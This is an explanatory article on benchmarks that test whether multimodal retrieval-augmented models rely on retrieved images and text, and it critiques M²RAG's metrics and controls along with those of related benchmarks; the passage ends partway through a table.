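# Benchmarks for testing whether multimodal models use retrieved image and text evidence

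## What it means for a model to use retrieved evidence

A multimodal model takes both images and text as input and produces text. For example, someone can show it a photograph of a church and ask when it was finished. Some of the answer may come from the photograph, but the rest usually comes from the model's internal knowledge, which is the information it can produce from its trained weights without any supplied documents. Papers usually call this "parametric knowledge" because the weights are the model's parameters. Internal knowledge has gaps, goes out of date, and comes without a source that a reader could check.

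Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the standard remedy. A search step finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer from the question and the documents. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Multimodal RAG searches images as well as text. Retrieved evidence is the text and images that the search step adds to the input.

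A RAG system can therefore reach an answer in two ways, and a correct answer looks the same either way. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with marked answers, cannot show which way the system used if it only counts correct answers.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user photographs a dog and asks what breed it is. The photograph is the query image because it is part of the question, unlike any picture the search retrieves later.

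An encoder, a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers, processes the question and the query image, having already processed every document in the collection. *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey of the field by Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), describes how encoders for different media map their inputs into one shared space, so that a picture of a beagle and a sentence about beagles end up close together. The retriever measures the distance between the question and each document and keeps the nearest few. Lewis and colleagues searched 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages this way and trained their system with five or ten passages per question.

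Closeness in that space is a crude guide to whether a document helps. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that examines each candidate next to the question and reorders the shortlist. *Pix2Evidence* (2026) is a recent example that works on screenshots of web pages cut into tiles: a retriever proposes candidate tiles, a reranker that handles both images and text selects the best of them, and a third model reads those and answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEG-RAG*, write the whole chain as three functions, which in plain words are:

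- candidates = Retriever(question, collection)
- final documents = Reranker(question, candidates)
- answer = Model(question, final documents)

A model can answer without drawing on the retrieved documents. It generates the answer piece by piece from both its input and its weights, and the two can mix within a single sentence. Lewis and colleagues observed this when their system, given "Hemingway" as input, produced a quiz clue naming two of his novels. The retrieved passages strongly influenced the opening of each title but had much less influence on the words after it. When the researchers gave the same kind of generator the fragment "The Sun" without any passages, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

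### The four tasks and their evidence

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Multi-Modal Contexts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines four tasks that recur in this research in one benchmark, M²RAG. What counts as evidence differs a good deal between the tasks.

In visual question answering, the model answers a question that depends on something visible. Sometimes the question includes a query image, as in the dog example. In M²RAG, the questions are text only and the images are among the documents. For example, one question is what animal appears in the painting of John Campbell, 1st Baron Cawdor, and the evidence consists of text passages and captioned images.

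In image captioning, the query is only an image, and the answer is a description of it. The retrieved evidence is a set of other images with their captions. M²RAG takes its captions from Wikimedia Commons, and they often name particular things, such as a church, that may be impossible to identify from the image alone. A retrieved caption can supply the name, but the only reason to apply it to the query image is that the two images look similar, and similar photographs may show different churches.

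In image reranking, the model receives a written description and a set of candidate images without captions, and sorts the images by how well they fit the description. Liu and colleagues rank the images by perplexity, which measures how unexpected the description's words are when the model is given a particular image. The image with the lowest perplexity goes first. Because the candidates are both the evidence and the items to be sorted, removing them would leave no task, so a tester can only change them.

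In fact verification, a model is given a claim, sometimes with a picture, and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. The verdict is about how the evidence bears on the claim, so "insufficient" can be the right verdict on a true claim. A model that recognises the claim from its training and answers "support" without regard to the documents has taken a shortcut, a way to reach the marked answer without the evidence the question was meant to require. Removing the evidence is an awkward test for this task too, because "insufficient" is then the sensible verdict whatever the annotators marked.

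### Evidence use as cause and effect

Saying that a model used a piece of evidence is a causal claim. It means that the model's answer to the same question would change if the evidence changed. Researchers can easily test this by giving the same weights the same question again, with one document altered and everything else unchanged. This is harder to test with people, because answering a question once affects how they answer it again.

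A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the comparison has a compact form. Let "question" include the query image if there is one. Three quantities matter:

- p(answer | question, evidence), the probability of the answer in the ordinary run, with the documents in the input;
- p(answer | question, no evidence), its probability in a no-evidence run, where the tester asks the same question with the retrieved documents removed;
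- p(answer | question, altered evidence), its probability when the documents are still there but one of them now states something else.

If removing the documents changes the probability, their presence made a difference. If altering them changes it, the answer depends on what they state.

Wang and colleagues score each document by comparison with the no-evidence run. They take the model's average log-probability for the correct answer with the document in the input and subtract the average without it. The average includes only informative words, because a word like "the" is easy to predict with or without the document. A high score means the document supports the answer, a score near zero means it is largely redundant, and a negative score means it is distracting or contradictory.

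That score follows only the correct answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, look at all possible answers at once. Their persuasion score for a context c and a question q is

Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ], summed over every answer a.

A measure of the total shift in a model's answer probabilities equals zero when the context leaves every probability unchanged, and it grows with any shift, including one towards a wrong answer. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) capture the direction of the shift in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* by fixing a target answer. The simplest version of their score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it, which ranges from −1 to 1. They also found contexts that changed the target's probability a lot without making it the top answer. If a document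 raises the probability of "beagle" from 0.55 to 0.95, the model prints "beagle" both times, and a benchmark that records only printed answers shows no effect.

*Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to retrieved pictures. In one example, a retrieved photograph closely matches the query image because both show a dog with its tongue out, but the dog is a different breed and the photograph doesn't help answer the question. Such a picture is a distractor, which is a supplied document or pictured object that resembles the right one but does not give the answer. The paper defines a picture's usefulness as the size of the shift it causes in the model's answers. A distractor that pulls the model towards the wrong breed also causes a shift, so the definition relies on the paper's further assumption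 that no candidate does harm. A test of evidence use measures whether the evidence influences the answer, which is separate from whether it helps.

### Correct, supported, found, caused

Much confusion in this literature comes from treating four properties of an answer as one.

An answer is correct if it matches the marked answer. This needs no documents at all.

Evidence supports an answer if a reader would agree that the answer follows from it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by asking whether a reader would accept the statement with "according to" and the name of the source in front of it. A passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues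 deliberately leave aside whether the source is true, so a wrong answer copied from a false document passes their test.

Annotators mark the documents that contain the answer as gold evidence. Evidence recall is the share of these documents that the search step returns, so a system that finds one of two scores 0.5. *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence recall along with the share of retrieved items that are gold and whether at least one gold item was retrieved. None of these three measures shows what the model did with the documents. Models also sometimes answer correctly without retrieving gold evidence. *Towards Mixed-Modal Retrieval for Universal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports many such cases and attributes them to the models' robustness to poor retrieval. The models could also have relied on internal knowledge, guessed correctly, or used a document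 that contained the answer but that annotators hadn't marked.

The fourth property, causation, is the hardest to observe. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then looked for a document that supported it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so inspecting it cannot show which happened.

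Without documents, Qwen2-VL, an openly available multimodal model, answered that the Cawdor painting includes a lion. With five retrieved documents, it correctly answered a dog. This comparison shows that the documents as a group changed the answer, but not which of them was responsible. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model extracted the dog from the retrieved painting. They may be right, but another of the five documents, a passage about a different artist, Oudry, also mentions a dog. Finding out which document changed the answer would require removing or altering them one at a time.

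### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions twice, once without evidence and once with it. It gets 110 right without evidence and 130 right with it. The gain of 20 looks like a measure of how much the model used the documents, but the question-by-question record could look like this:

| | Right with evidence | Wrong with evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without evidence** | 95 | 15 | 110 |
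| **Wrong without evidence** | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| **Total** | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The documents corrected 35 answers and made 15 correct answers wrong. Both kinds of change count as using evidence, so at least 50 answers changed with the evidence, although the net gain is only 20. Another model that corrected 20 answers and got none newly wrong would have the same net gain with far less influence from the documents. *FAITH* (2026) describes real cases of both kinds of change, including one labelled "Misleading Override", in which a model had the right answer until a retrieved passage contradicted it.

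*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether a gain in paired results like these could be due to chance. The test counts only the questions whose mark changed, here 50, which split 35 to 15. A fair coin tossed 50 times would give a split at least that uneven about seven times in a thousand. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If its answers vary from run to run, some of the 50 marks would have changed even if the evidence had not.

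The 95 questions that the model got right both times are the hardest to interpret. They make up nearly three quarters of the correct answers in the run with evidence. In that run, the model could have answered them from either its weights or the documents, so it may have used the documents on all 95 or on none. From these results alone, the share of the 130 correct answers that depended on the documents could be anywhere from 27 percent (the 35 corrections) to 100 percent.

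The documents may have changed the model's answers to the 55 questions it got wrong both times, from one wrong answer to another. A table that only marks answers right or wrong does not show this change.

To learn anything about the 95 questions, a tester has to make the two sources disagree. Suppose the tester edits the gold document for each question so that it gives a different answer, runs the questions again, and finds that the model switches to the edited answer on 60 and keeps its original answer on 35. For the 60, the document's content controls the model's answer. For the 35, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have processed the document and given more weight to its internal knowledge. Altered evidence can therefore demonstrate use more easily than neglect, and when a document is in fact false, keeping the original answer may be the better behaviour.

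### Where the comparisons come from

The no-evidence comparison measures a model's scores with and without retrieved documents, and small choices in the prompt affect the result. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) uses the same instructions in both runs and leaves the text and image fields blank in the no-evidence run, so that a difference in score cannot come from a difference in phrasing. But the instructions still tell the model to answer from the provided evidence. A model that follows them literally may decline to answer when there is none, which lowers its no-evidence score and makes retrieval look more useful than it was. Using a separate prompt for the no-evidence run avoids this problem but reintroduces the difference in phrasing.

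A tester can also skip the search and put the gold evidence straight into the input. If the model still fails, the retriever did not cause the failure. Adding distractors tests whether the model can pick out the relevant document. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) places one gold document at a random position among four distractors found by keyword search. It first replaces the names in its documents with substitutes, assuming that the model can then no longer get the marked answer from internal knowledge.

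Lewis and colleagues ran an early test that changed the evidence without using false documents. They asked their system who held each of 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, and switched the Wikipedia index it retrieved from. It named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, it got 12 percent and 4 percent. The model's weights stayed the same, so the difference came from the documents. Later studies more often use planted evidence, which is a document altered to contradict the answer the model would otherwise give.

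Deswal combines several of these manipulations on a small, text-only set of 40 questions. One question asks for the year of the Sichuan earthquake, and the model meets it in four versions:

| Documents in the input | Expected response |
|---|---|
| A passage that gives 2008 | "2008", with a citation |
| The same passage among unrelated ones | "2008", with a citation |
| Only the unrelated passages | No answer |
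| The original passage and one that gives 2010 | A report of the conflict |

A model that still answers "2008" when given only the unrelated passages fails the item, even though it is right about the earthquake, because Deswal tests whether the answer depends on the evidence.

Other designs help assess the remaining properties. Audits of question sets can reveal questions that a model can answer without the intended evidence, and answers marked correct that the evidence does not support. Fact-checking benchmarks that grade the evidence as well as the verdict measure what a system found. Citations and search records show which documents the system cited or opened, but neither proves that a document affected the answer. Other tests address causation by using claims newer than the model. The aim is to make p(answer | question, no evidence) so low that a correct answer, barring a lucky guess,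 must come from the documents.

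## Running four tasks with and without retrieved documents

M²RAG tests the same two models with and without retrieved documents on four tasks, using the same retriever for each. Liu and colleagues built it from two older datasets, and how those datasets were made probably explains some of the results better than the models do.

### Building the test sets

The captioning, question answering and reranking tasks use pictures and questions from *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers saw six related pictures from Wikimedia Commons and wrote three questions, each answerable from one or two of the pictures. They were told to avoid questions that a text search could easily answer. One question was which of two festivals, one in Austria and one in Japan, has a castle in the background. Workers also wrote text questions, which combine facts from at least two passages. No question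 needs both a picture and a separate passage. The answers are full sentences, which matters a good deal for scoring.

For question answering, Liu and colleagues took equal numbers of picture questions and text questions. For captioning and reranking, they randomly picked image-caption pairs with a similarity score above 0.65 and used the same test pairs for both tasks. Each task has 3,000 test items, and every task except reranking also has 3,000 training items.

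WebQA's standard setting supplies about 40 candidate documents per question. M²RAG replaces these with a search through 389,750 images and 787,697 passages. For captioning, M²RAG removes the 6,000 training and test images from the collection so that the retriever cannot return a query image with its own caption. The reranking collection still has all 389,750 images, which implies that it includes the image each description belongs to.

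The fact verification task uses the dataset that Mishra, Suryavardan and colleagues (2022) present in *FACTIFY*. They paired tweets from news accounts, such as CNN and ABC, then kept one tweet in each pair as the claim and replaced the other with the full article it linked to. They labeled a pair "Support" if the similarity score for the two tweets' texts was above a threshold, and "Insufficient" if it was below the threshold but the texts shared enough words. They then split each of these classes in two by whether the images matched. "Refute" items came from fact-checking websites, where the article debunking a false claim served as the document.

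Liu and colleagues sampled the five classes equally and then merged them into three. The 3,000 test claims should therefore contain 1,200 marked "Support", 1,200 marked "Insufficient" and 600 marked "Refute". A model that always answered "Support" would get 40 percent right.

### Zero, one, three and five documents

The retriever, VISTA, feeds image features into a text encoder, so one network can encode a passage, a picture, or a picture with its caption. Liu and colleagues gave the top one, three or five documents from VISTA to two open models from 2024, MiniCPM-V 2.6 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL (7 billion). They also fine-tuned both models to answer from retrieved documents, a method they call MM-RAIT.

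In the paper's main results, the no-evidence run is the first row for each model, labeled "Vanilla RAG" with no number of documents. The text describes vanilla RAG as using retrieved documents, but MiniCPM-V's scores in that row (17.58 for captioning, 32.78 for question answering and 41.13 for fact verification) also appear in a second table for the plain model with zero documents. Qwen2-VL's three scores match in the same way. The table below labels this row "none".

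| Model | Documents | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (CIDEr) | Fact verification (accuracy, %) | Reranking (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | none | 18.39 | 82.65 | 43.03 | – |
| | top 1 | 43.76 | 119.92 | 54.83 | 12.17 |
| | top 3 | 37.89 | 124.16 | 56.33 | 10.77 |
| | top 5 | 36.09 | 114.21 | 55.33 | 11.15 |
| | top 5, MM-RAIT | 77.08 | 266.47 | 60.17 | 10.32 |
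| Qwen2-VL | none | 26.01 | 153.40 | 45.43 | – |
| | top 1 | 46.32 | 187.99 | 51.60 | 12.17 |
| | top 3 | 45.08 | 178.28 | 52.43 | 9.88 |
| | top 5 | 44.45 | 181.56 | 52.00 | 9.71 |
| | top 5, MM-RAIT | 123.97 | 329.05 | 65.13 | 9.15 |

CIDEr measures overlap with reference wording, and FID compares two sets of images. Both have problems that come up below.

Except in reranking, the first document brings most of the gain, and later ones add little or do harm. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same in *mRAG*, which tested Qwen2-VL on Encyclopedic-VQA, a set of questions about photographed species and landmarks. Going from one reranked document to five raised the share of questions with the right article in the input from 66.42 to 80.8 percent, but accuracy, as judged by GPT-4.1, fell by 2.11 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model favours whatever comes first and that irrelevant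 documents confuse it. They also ran each model with gold evidence. M²RAG has no such run and does not report evidence recall, so when a fifth document fails to help, readers cannot tell whether the search was bad or the model misread a good document.

The no-evidence accuracies in fact verification, 43.03 and 45.43 percent, are barely above the 40 percent a model would score by always answering "Support". This is unsurprising, because the model doesn't see the article that each verdict refers to. The prompts for the two runs also differ. The prompt without documents requires the model to judge from its own knowledge, while the prompt with documents allows it to use both the documents and its own knowledge. A model could therefore follow the second prompt fully and still ignore the evidence.

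Searching 41,000 articles creates another scoring problem, because "Insufficient" describes a claim's relation to one particular article. If the retriever finds a different article that supports the claim, "Support" is the right reading of the evidence but still counts as an error.

### Removing the text or the images

To find out which kind of evidence helps, Liu and colleagues repeated the runs once without image features and once without text. The text-only runs kept the captions of retrieved pictures. The scores below are from runs with three retrieved documents. Captioning and question answering use ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap. Fact verification uses F1, which combines the share of a model's verdicts of a given kind that are right with the share of claims of that kind that it identifies.

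| Task and model | No documents | Text only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact verification, MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 41.13 | 53.21 | 43.61 | 54.01 |
| Fact verification, Qwen2-VL | 34.23 | 43.16 | 33.56 | 41.94 |
| Question answering, MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 32.78 | 38.25 | 37.57 | 38.46 |
| Question answering, Qwen2-VL | 39.05 | 41.02 | 43.10 | 41.90 |
| Captioning, Qwen2-VL | 19.48 | 26.87 | 19.12 | 25.70 |

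In fact verification, nearly all the improvement comes from retrieved text. Three text documents raise MiniCPM-V's F1 by 12 points, while three images raise it by 2.5. For Qwen2-VL, images alone lower F1 by 0.67 points, which could easily be chance on 3,000 claims.

Pictures can do little to help predict these labels, so the results don't show that the models cannot use pictures as evidence. In Factify, text similarity alone separates "Support" from "Insufficient". The picture check only split each of these classes in two, and merging the halves removed that distinction. On the original five classes, which kept the distinction, Mishra and colleagues raised the best F1 of their simple classifiers from 41.33 to 53.09 percent by adding image similarity.

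In question answering, images alone help Qwen2-VL more than text alone, and adding the text back lowers the score. Half of these questions are about something visible, so images should matter here, as they do in MRAG-Bench, a benchmark whose retrieved evidence is all images. The images-only runs may have contained fewer than three documents, because removing the text from a text passage leaves nothing. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal search, controls for a similar problem by replacing the removed image with a plain grey one when a model must receive an image.

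In the captioning task, retrieved images alone do not help Qwen2-VL, and retrieved captions alone work slightly better than images and captions together. The model is therefore probably not comparing the retrieved images with the query image before it uses their captions.

Liu and colleagues also split the question-answering results by where the answer is found. On questions answerable from text, the untuned models scored about the same whether they received text, images or both. The researchers say the models seem insensitive to the retrieved context, likely because they rely heavily on internal knowledge. The scores could also have stayed flat because the measure barely changes when the answer does.

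### Scores that follow the wording

BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr compare a model's sentence with a reference sentence. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr also counts shared runs of words but gives more weight to rare runs.

ROUGE-L can give a right answer and a wrong one the same score, as it does for the Cawdor painting. The reference answer is "A dog is included in the painting of John Campbell, 1st Baron Cawdor." Qwen2-VL's two answers are "The painting of John Campbell, 1st Baron Cawdor includes a lion" and the same sentence with "dog". The longest sequence each shares with the reference is the eight words from "the painting" to "Cawdor". The reference has 13 words and each answer has 11, so both answers score 2 × 8 / (13 + 11), or 0.67. The one-word answer "dog"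 would score 0.14.

Chang and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that word overlap rewards copying the question even when the key information is missing. WebQA therefore scores fluency and the presence of the right keywords separately. On the keyword measure, GPT-3, a text-only model, scored 42.8 on text questions with no evidence and 74.8 with gold evidence. GPT-3 is a different model, and gold evidence is better than what a retriever finds, but the 32-point rise suggests that text questions of this kind can be very sensitive to documents when they are scored on the answer itself. On picture questions, where GPT-3 received only written descriptions of the images, gold evidence made little difference except for colours. Scores went from 26.7 to 27.4 on yes/no questions and from 14.2 to 13.8 on counting questions.

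No keyword score is available for captions. A retrieved caption supplies a name and also shows how captions in the collection usually read. M²RAG's prompt introduces the retrieved images as "examples". *UniRAG* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by giving models randomly chosen image-caption pairs as a control. The scores are CIDEr on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

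| Model | No example | One random example | One retrieved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 43.8 | 79.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 79.2 | 166.9 |

For Gemini-Pro, a caption for an unrelated picture produced 90 percent of the gain. Most of LLaVA's gain, by contrast, depended on a relevant example, but that is not clearly a success either, because copying the top retrieved caption word for word would have scored 218.2. GPT-4o gained nothing from one retrieved example, although five retrieved examples raised its score to about 90 and five random ones lowered it to 61.1.

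Other captioning studies also found copying. *Retrieval-augmented Image Captioning* (2023) includes cases where the model copied a whole retrieved sentence and others where retrieval helped, such as a caption that led it to recognise a hot dog it had otherwise called a sandwich. In *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (2024), more than half of the words that a model had probably copied appeared in more than one of its retrieved captions. Style can also lower a score. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) compared several collections of captions with MSCOCO's references, and captions crawled from the web scored lowest on CIDEr. The paper attributes this to their substantially different style, though it describes them as richer in meaning.

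M²RAG has no random-caption control, so it does not separate captioning gains due to facts from those due to style. Some of the gain is surely factual, because in one case a model named the Library of Congress only after retrieval, and CIDEr gives extra weight to rare phrases like that. A check that ignores reference wording would help. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) uses one, giving each generated caption to an image-search model and counting how often the correct image ranks first.

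### What fine-tuning added

The same doubt applies more strongly to MM-RAIT. Liu and colleagues trained each model to maximize the probability of the reference sentence, given the question and five retrieved documents. This rewards learning to write like a WebQA annotator as much as finding the answer in the documents. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to run the fine-tuned model with no documents.

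The images-only runs come close to that control for captioning because they remove every retrieved caption. In these runs, fine-tuning still raised Qwen2-VL's ROUGE-L from 19.12 to 35.32. Restoring the captions raised the fine-tuned model's score only to 39.11. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on reading retrieved text and most likely came from learned style.

Results on WebQA, which scores fluency and keyword accuracy separately, also suggest that more fluent answers can be less accurate. *MMAPG* (2025) describes a system with no fine-tuning that scored 65.9 on keyword accuracy and 56.4 on fluency. Solar, a fine-tuned system in the same comparison, scored lower on keyword accuracy (58.9) but higher on fluency (60.9). Another fine-tuned system, SKURG, scored only 47.8 on fluency, so fine-tuning does not guarantee fluent answers. *MMRAG-RFT* (2025) still uses the separate scores,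 so they remain available for rescoring M²RAG's question-answering outputs.

Accuracy gains in fact verification can also be misleading, although the task has no reference sentence to imitate, because fine-tuning can teach a model to recognise where a claim came from. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Entailment for Fact Verification* (Patwa, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that used Factify's five classes. All nine ranked teams scored between 93 and 100 percent F1 on "Refute", far above their scores on most other classes. The organisers suggest this could be because the "Refute" items came from a different source. The winning team gave its classifier the web domains of the claim and the document.

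A model that recognised every "Refute" item this way and guessed at random between the other two verdicts would get those 600 items right and about half of the remaining 2,400, for an accuracy of 60 percent. Fine-tuned MiniCPM-V scored 60.17 percent and fine-tuned Qwen2-VL 65.13 percent. This does not prove that either model took the shortcut, and separate scores for each verdict would show whether it could have. The shortcut is also plausible because fine-tuned Qwen2-VL reached an F1 of 57.90 from images alone, up from 33.56 before training, although the task's labels depend so little on pictures.

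### Ranking images and scoring the ranking

Reranking works differently from the other tasks. For each candidate image, the model computes the perplexity of the description:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(word t | earlier words, image) ),

where T is the number of words and the sum runs over all of them. The description stays the same for every candidate, so familiar or awkward wording affects all of them equally. A model that ignored the images would give every candidate the same perplexity and could not rank them. A ranking that reliably puts the right image first would therefore be good evidence that the model used the images.

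Unfortunately, M²RAG's score does not check whether the right image comes first. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, was designed for judging image generators. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those numbers (how they vary together) in two sets of images, here the reference images and the images the model chose:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

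The FID formula doesn't account for which image belongs to which description. If a model picks the right pictures for descriptions of a lighthouse and a steam engine, swapping the two pictures makes both choices wrong. The set of chosen images stays the same, however, so μ, Σ and FID don't change. The same is true of swaps across all 3,000 queries. If the chosen set were identical to the reference set, FID would be a perfect 0 even with every picture under the wrong description.

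When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave the image generator LaVIT one random example, its FID, which measures how closely the generated images as a whole resemble the reference set, improved from 64.80 to 26.90. But its CLIP Score, which measures how well each image fits its own description, fell from 26.27 to 22.43.

M²RAG's reranking scores are hard to interpret for this reason. Both models score 12.17 with one candidate because there is nothing to rerank, so 12.17 is the retriever's score. Qwen2-VL's improvement to 9.71 with five candidates probably reflects some better choices, but almost any number of descriptions could have been given the right image.

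Two standard measures, Recall@1 and mean reciprocal rank, would give that number. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the right image ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the right image's position, so first place scores 1, second place scores 0.5, and a missing image scores 0. Hu and colleagues used both to compare rerankers of Wikipedia articles. On Encyclopedic-VQA, one method raised Recall@1 from 62.61 to 66.42 percent and another cut it to 43.85. The same scoring should work for M²RAG, since the target images appear to be in the collection. A strict Recall@1 would penalise a model for choosing a different but equally good photograph of the same fountain, while FID would not. Annotators could address this by marking every candidate that fits the description.

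### Newer models

MiniCPM-V 2.6 and Qwen2-VL are small and two years old, so M²RAG's results provide little information about how current models handle evidence. Several 2026 studies repeat parts of its design with newer models or on a larger scale.

*M4-RAG* (2026) compares no retrieval, text-only retrieval and multimodal retrieval on questions in 42 languages. In its example, a model has to name an Indian rice dish in a photograph. It answers "Yellow Rice" or "Biryani" until multimodal retrieval supplies evidence about lemon rice, then correctly answers "Chitranna".

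*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) separates questions about figures in documents by whether the caption contains the answer. Given text only, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each got 20 percent of the caption-answerable questions and none of those that required the picture. With images as well, GPT-4o-mini got 37.1 percent of the caption-answerable questions and 8.6 percent of the others, while Gemini got 31.4 and 5.7 percent. All of these scores are whole multiples of 1/35, so each group may contain only a few dozen questions, but the gap between the groups is still large enough to matter. A combined score would mostly reflect how many questions of each kind the test contained.

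*OmniVCBench* (2026) suggests that retrieved material can help slightly even when it doesn't contain the answer. For each question about a scientific figure, its retrieval test adds three similar questions with their answers, all taken from other articles. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 33.82 to 35.41 percent, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Searching by image alone or by text alone brought no gain. A benchmark that attributes every improvement of a point or two to evidence could instead be measuring the effect of adding similar examples.

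### Reading an average gain

Liu and colleagues report that MM-RAIT brings an average improvement of over 27 percent for MiniCPM-V and 34 percent for Qwen2-VL. Subtracting the untuned top-5 scores from the fine-tuned ones and averaging across all nine measures, with the sign reversed for FID, gives 27.1 and 34.9. The published figures therefore seem to be averages of raw points on unrelated scales, not percentages. CIDEr, which can go far above 100, accounts for 79 percent of MiniCPM-V's total gain and 72 percent of Qwen2-VL's. MiniCPM-V's fact-checking accuracy rose by less than five points.

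Averages in a single unit are easier to interpret but, as in the 200-question example, they don't show how many answers changed. With three documents, untuned MiniCPM-V went from about 1,291 correct verdicts to 1,690, which is good evidence that the documents and the changed prompt together improved its overall results on these claims. At least 399 verdicts went from wrong to right, but the share that changed in either direction could be anywhere from 13 to 99 percent. Publishing both verdicts for each claim would show the exact share.

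## Questions that need a retrieved picture

In M²RAG, retrieved pictures alone barely helped with fact verification because the labels depended little on them. Other benchmarks use questions that can be answered only from a picture. A tester can check that text is not enough by giving the model the gold text and the gold images separately.

Cai and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on CrossModalQA. Its 1,863 questions have no query image, but each requires evidence from both Wikipedia articles and Wikimedia Commons images. In "text to picture" questions, the model uses articles to identify the subject of the question, then finds a visible detail, such as its colour, in a picture. "Picture to text" questions describe what something looks like and ask for a fact about it. The scores below are the percentage of answers that are entirely correct and complete.

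| Evidence supplied | Picture to text | Text to picture | All five question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 29.8 | 24.3 |
| Gold texts | 75.7 | 31.1 | 49.8 |
| Gold images | 30.9 | 66.6 | 50.2 |
| Both | 77.3 | 64.2 | 66.1 |

On text-to-picture questions, the gold texts raised GPT-4o's score by 1.3 points and the gold images raised it by 36.8. This is strong evidence that the articles lack the answers and that GPT-4o can get them from the pictures. It doesn't show that GPT-4o can do the whole task, because supplying the right picture also reveals which thing the question is about. Cai and colleagues call this a shortcut, and think it explains why GPT-4o scored slightly higher with images alone than with images and texts together.

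Evidence retrieved by real search led to much lower scores than gold evidence. All three retrieval systems in the comparison used GPT-4o to write the answers, and they scored between 14.2 and 19.2, below GPT-4o with no evidence.

### A car from an unusual angle

*MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) has 16,130 images and 1,353 multiple-choice questions, each with a query image. The questions cover nine scenarios. In four, the object is hard to recognise because of the angle, the distance, an obstruction or a frame that shows only part of it. In another four, the object has aged, bent out of shape, lost a part or changed biologically. The ninth is about which region of the world an object comes from.

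Suppose the query image shows a car from above and the model has to identify it from about four options. The gold evidence is five photographs of the same kind of car, which the researchers picked by hand to show it clearly, for example from the front. The model has to match the car in the photographs to the one in the query image, recognise it from the easier view, and choose its name.

The retrieved photographs have no captions, so unless the name is visible on the car, the model has to supply it from its internal knowledge. Hu and colleagues intended this, and write that the gold images should "resonate with" that knowledge. A model that never learned the car's name may therefore gain little from even a perfect photograph of it.

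To check whether pictures help more than text, Hu and colleagues also gave two models text from Wikipedia. Gold text raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 1.77 points, and gold images raised it by 5.64. For the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, gold text lowered accuracy by 2.37 points, while gold images raised it by 9.53. But in the scenario where the object was far away, gold text raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 10.79 points and gold images by only 5.88.

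### The share of errors removed

GPT-4o was the strongest of the 14 models that Hu and colleagues tested. Gold images raised its accuracy by 5.82 points, from 68.68 to 74.50 percent, while people gained 33.16 points from the same kind of help. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o struggles to use retrieved pictures effectively.

The raw gains exaggerate the difference. People started at 38.47 percent and reached 71.63, which is still below GPT-4o's final score. GPT-4o got only 31.32 percent of the questions wrong without evidence, so it could not have gained 33.16 points even with a perfect score. A fairer measure divides the gain by the room for improvement:

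share of errors removed = (score with evidence − no-evidence score) / (100 − no-evidence score)

The formula gives 54 percent for people (33.16 / 61.53) and 19 percent for GPT-4o (5.82 / 31.32). The table applies it to several systems with gold images. The scores for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 come from Luo and colleagues, who ran the same benchmark in 2026.

| | No evidence | Gold images | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
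|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.47 | 71.63 | 33.16 | 54% |
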